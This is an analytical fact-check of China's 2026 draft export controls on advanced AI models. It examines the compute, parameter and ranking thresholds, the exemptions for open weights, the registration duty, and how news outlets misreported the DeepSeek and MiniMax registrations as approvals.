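### The thresholds

According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

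- at least 10^26 computing operations, presumably in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- capabilities among the ten best in the world

Readers often get the parameter figure wrong. Chinese uses 亿 (100 million) as a unit for large numbers, so 20000亿 is 2 trillion, not 20 billion or 20 trillion.

The draft would also ban exports of large models that offer services after being trained on China's "core data" (核心数据), and restrict exports of those trained on "important data" (重要数据). Both are legal categories, and core data has the stricter protection. The ban would extend to high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

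The draft sets separate thresholds for agents. For example, it would restrict planning technology that can split a job into at least 20 linked subtasks with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them. It would also cover systems in which at least 60 agents work together, if they also meet conditions on speed and consistency. A company's results could depend heavily on the tasks it chose for the test.

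#### Which condition a model meets first

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters on any one token, and only those count in this calculation. Suppose a model has more than 2 trillion parameters but uses 60 billion at a time. The number of training tokens it would need to reach the computing threshold is:

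10^26 / (6 × 60,000,000,000) ≈ 280 trillion

That is an enormous amount of text, so a model of this kind could exceed the parameter threshold while staying well below the computing threshold.

The ranking condition is the hardest to apply. Rong does not specify whose ranking counts, and public rankings often disagree. A model could also leave the top ten just because American companies released better ones. A company planning a release several months ahead could not be sure whether its model would meet the condition.

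#### Four Chinese models

TMTPost's August article *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives parameter counts for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. Rong gives a count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and puts Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Does it meet a condition? | Are its weights public? | Probable treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, on size | Yes | Published version exempt |
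| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.5 trillion | Yes, on size | Rong refers to an open version | Any published version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Yes, on size | No | Restricted, but foreigners can still use it online |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes, on ranking, according to Rong | Yes | Published version exempt |

TMTPost's figures need some caution, because the same article attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI. But a small error would not change the result. Kimi K3 would have to be about 29% smaller than reported to fall below 2 trillion parameters, and Qwen 3.8 about 43% smaller. Rong also puts both models above 2 trillion, though the two articles may have taken their figures from the same source.

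Judged by size alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls outside the controls, but its ranking brings it under them if Rong is right about the top ten. Even then, the exemption for public technology covers the published version, because DeepSeek has already released the full weights.

### What the controls would mean for open models

The announcement excludes technology that has "already" (已) entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. "Public domain" here must mean publicly available rather than free of copyright, because open-source software normally comes with a copyright licence. The controls therefore do not require anyone to take down existing weights, and they could do little about copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

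The word "already" excludes new models from this exemption. The ministry said in its questions and answers that open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences and similar help, and that companies could "basically" (基本) export as soon as they filed. A new model above a threshold would therefore need a licence, but the ministry says it would grant it almost immediately. Once the weights were public, they should fall under the exemption.

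Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily free the rest of its technology from export restrictions. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report from the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), lists training methods among the technologies in the draft. A company can publish a model without publishing its training methods, so it could probably give the weights away under an automatic licence and still need an ordinary one to sell the methods to a foreign partner. Rong's conclusion that open models face no real restriction is therefore more likely to hold for the weights than for the knowledge used to make them.

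The ministry said that the controls would not cover foreign users' access to a model, even a restricted one, through a programming interface (API), an app, a website or software sold as an online service. They would also not cover small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

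These rules are much milder than a closure, but they would give the government a new checkpoint. Companies would have to file each new open release that met a threshold. If the ministry later wanted to delay one, it could stop issuing automatic licences for that kind of model without building a new system. The word "basically" also leaves room for exceptions. A cautious company might hold back a strong model because it was unsure whether the training data included anything in a protected category.

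The ministry's other statements point towards more openness. It said that the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export and that it would remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a similar earlier revision, in which the ministry dropped controls on traditional Chinese architecture. The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so how a model is treated may depend partly on its destination.

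### How a registration became an approval

Within a week of the announcement, news spread that DeepSeek and MiniMax had used the new procedure. It originated in a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, the two companies had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), a short item from the Chinese service 第一财经, relayed the post just before midnight on 22 October.

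English-language reports the next day used stronger wording. The News International's *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* (2026) reported that the companies had "secured approval". *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) also traced the news to the CCTV-linked account. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) first described a registration but later called it an approval. A logo credit at the end suggests that this story came from the Economic Times, an Indian newspaper.

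All four reports go back to the same post, so together they are no stronger evidence than Yicai's short item. The Chinese word was 登记 (registration), and the announcement does not say that an official must approve anything at this stage. ChinaTechNews correctly explained that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, but it credited the account with the distinction between exporting technology and offering an online service, which the ministry had drawn six days earlier.

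Cailian Press added that, according to a STAR Market Daily reporter, MiniMax's registration covered some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and overseas licensing. The reporter did not name the source, who could have been connected to the original post. The report is some evidence of what the registration covered, but weaker evidence than a statement from MiniMax or a record from the ministry.

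It is also unclear what DeepSeek registered. Yicai's item does not name a release, and its list of related articles shows that DeepSeek had just published DeepInfer, its software for running models. DeepSeek may have registered that software, although Cailian Press says both companies registered models.

If the post is accurate, two leading companies completed registration within a week and went on publishing. That is useful evidence about the temporary system, but weaker evidence about the licences that will follow. The post also came from a state-affiliated account, whose operators had an obvious reason to choose two reassuring examples and leave out companies that had trouble registering.

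### Five summaries beside the text

The main accounts of the controls were more accurate about the numbers than about legal status. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) had the right totals and put the word "draft" later in its headline. However, it described the banned models as trained on "national key sensitive data", which blurs the distinction between core data and important data. That distinction determined whether a model could be exported with a licence or not at all.

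AsiaOne's story covered the catalogue, the registration duty, online access, and the different treatment of published and new open technology. Its headline linked the controls to rivalry with the United States, a reasonable interpretation that is not in the ministry's text. The ministry said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, but it could be expected to say that whatever its motive.

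China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), a note for businesses dated 2 November, still called the controls "proposed". Its summary warned that they could affect foreign companies' access to Chinese technology. Concordia AI's explanation, published on 29 October, said the controls were "not the end of open weight".

| Source | What its headline or summary conveys | Verdict | Reason |
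|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times | China adds 40 technologies in a draft catalogue | Incomplete | Omits the registration duty already in force |
| AsiaOne | Beijing seeks a tighter grip on AI exports | Right | The article covers both instruments, though it leaves registration to the end |
| China Briefing | Proposed controls could affect foreign companies' access | Incomplete | Omits registration and the exemptions for open models |
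| Concordia AI | The controls are not the end of open weights | Right | Existing weights are exempt, and new releases would get automatic licences |
| The News International | China clears two companies for global deployment | Wrong | The companies registered; the report turns this into official approval |

These verdicts apply only to the headline or summary, except for AsiaOne, where the whole article is short enough to judge. A full article can differ greatly from its headline. Rong's headline wrongly calls the announcement an "AI ban", but the article explains the exemptions in detail. The headline of China Daily's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), a Xinhua story, describes the draft catalogue accurately but, like the Global Times headline, doesn't indicate that companies already had obligations.

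### The position in December 2026

The comment period ended on 15 November. The catalogue is very probably still a draft on 5 December, because adopting it within three weeks would be unusually quick. The ministry published the revision that covered battery technology for comment on 2 January 2025 and adopted it that July. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final around the end of April 2027, though one precedent is not enough for a firm forecast. The registration duty stays in force until the controls become final. Anyone who needs certainty can check the ministry's policy page for a later announcement on the catalogue (《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》).

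The original claim can now be split into parts. The percentages are judgments based on the evidence above, not calculations.

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Officials discussed limits with leading companies before October | True | 95% |
| China has proposed export controls on its most capable models | True | Over 99% |
| Companies already have to register some exports of AI technology | True | 97% |
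| The controls withdraw open weights that are already public | False | 97% |
| The controls stop companies from publishing new open weights | False as drafted | 90% |
| The controls cut foreigners off from Chinese models online | False as drafted | 95% |
| By the end of 2027, the controls will lead a company to delay a leading open model or keep it closed | Uncertain | About a 30% chance that it happens |

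As of December 2026, China has proposed licences for exports of its most advanced AI technology, with automatic licences for open releases, and already requires companies to register some exports. It is therefore wrong to say that China is closing off its open AI models.

Reading the ministry's questions and answers did the most to change the estimated chance that China would stop its companies from publishing new open weights. After the July reports, a reader might reasonably have put that chance at 30%, and the October headlines could have raised it to 60%. The announcement itself would not have lowered it much, because it exempts only technology that is already public. In the questions and answers, the ministry promises automatic licences for new releases, which lowers the estimate to about 10%.

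Separating the draft from the registration duty mattered almost as much, because it showed that companies already had to obey only the registration duty. Checking the word 登记 ("registration") then showed that the supposed approvals of DeepSeek and MiniMax were not approvals. Working through the thresholds took longer and changed less, since the treatment of open releases matters more than whether a model has 1.6 trillion or 2.8 trillion parameters.

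When the final catalogue appears, a reader can search it and its annexes for 开源 (open source) and 自动许可 (automatic licence). If the final text drops the automatic licence for open releases or adds conditions to it, the 10% figure will be too low.
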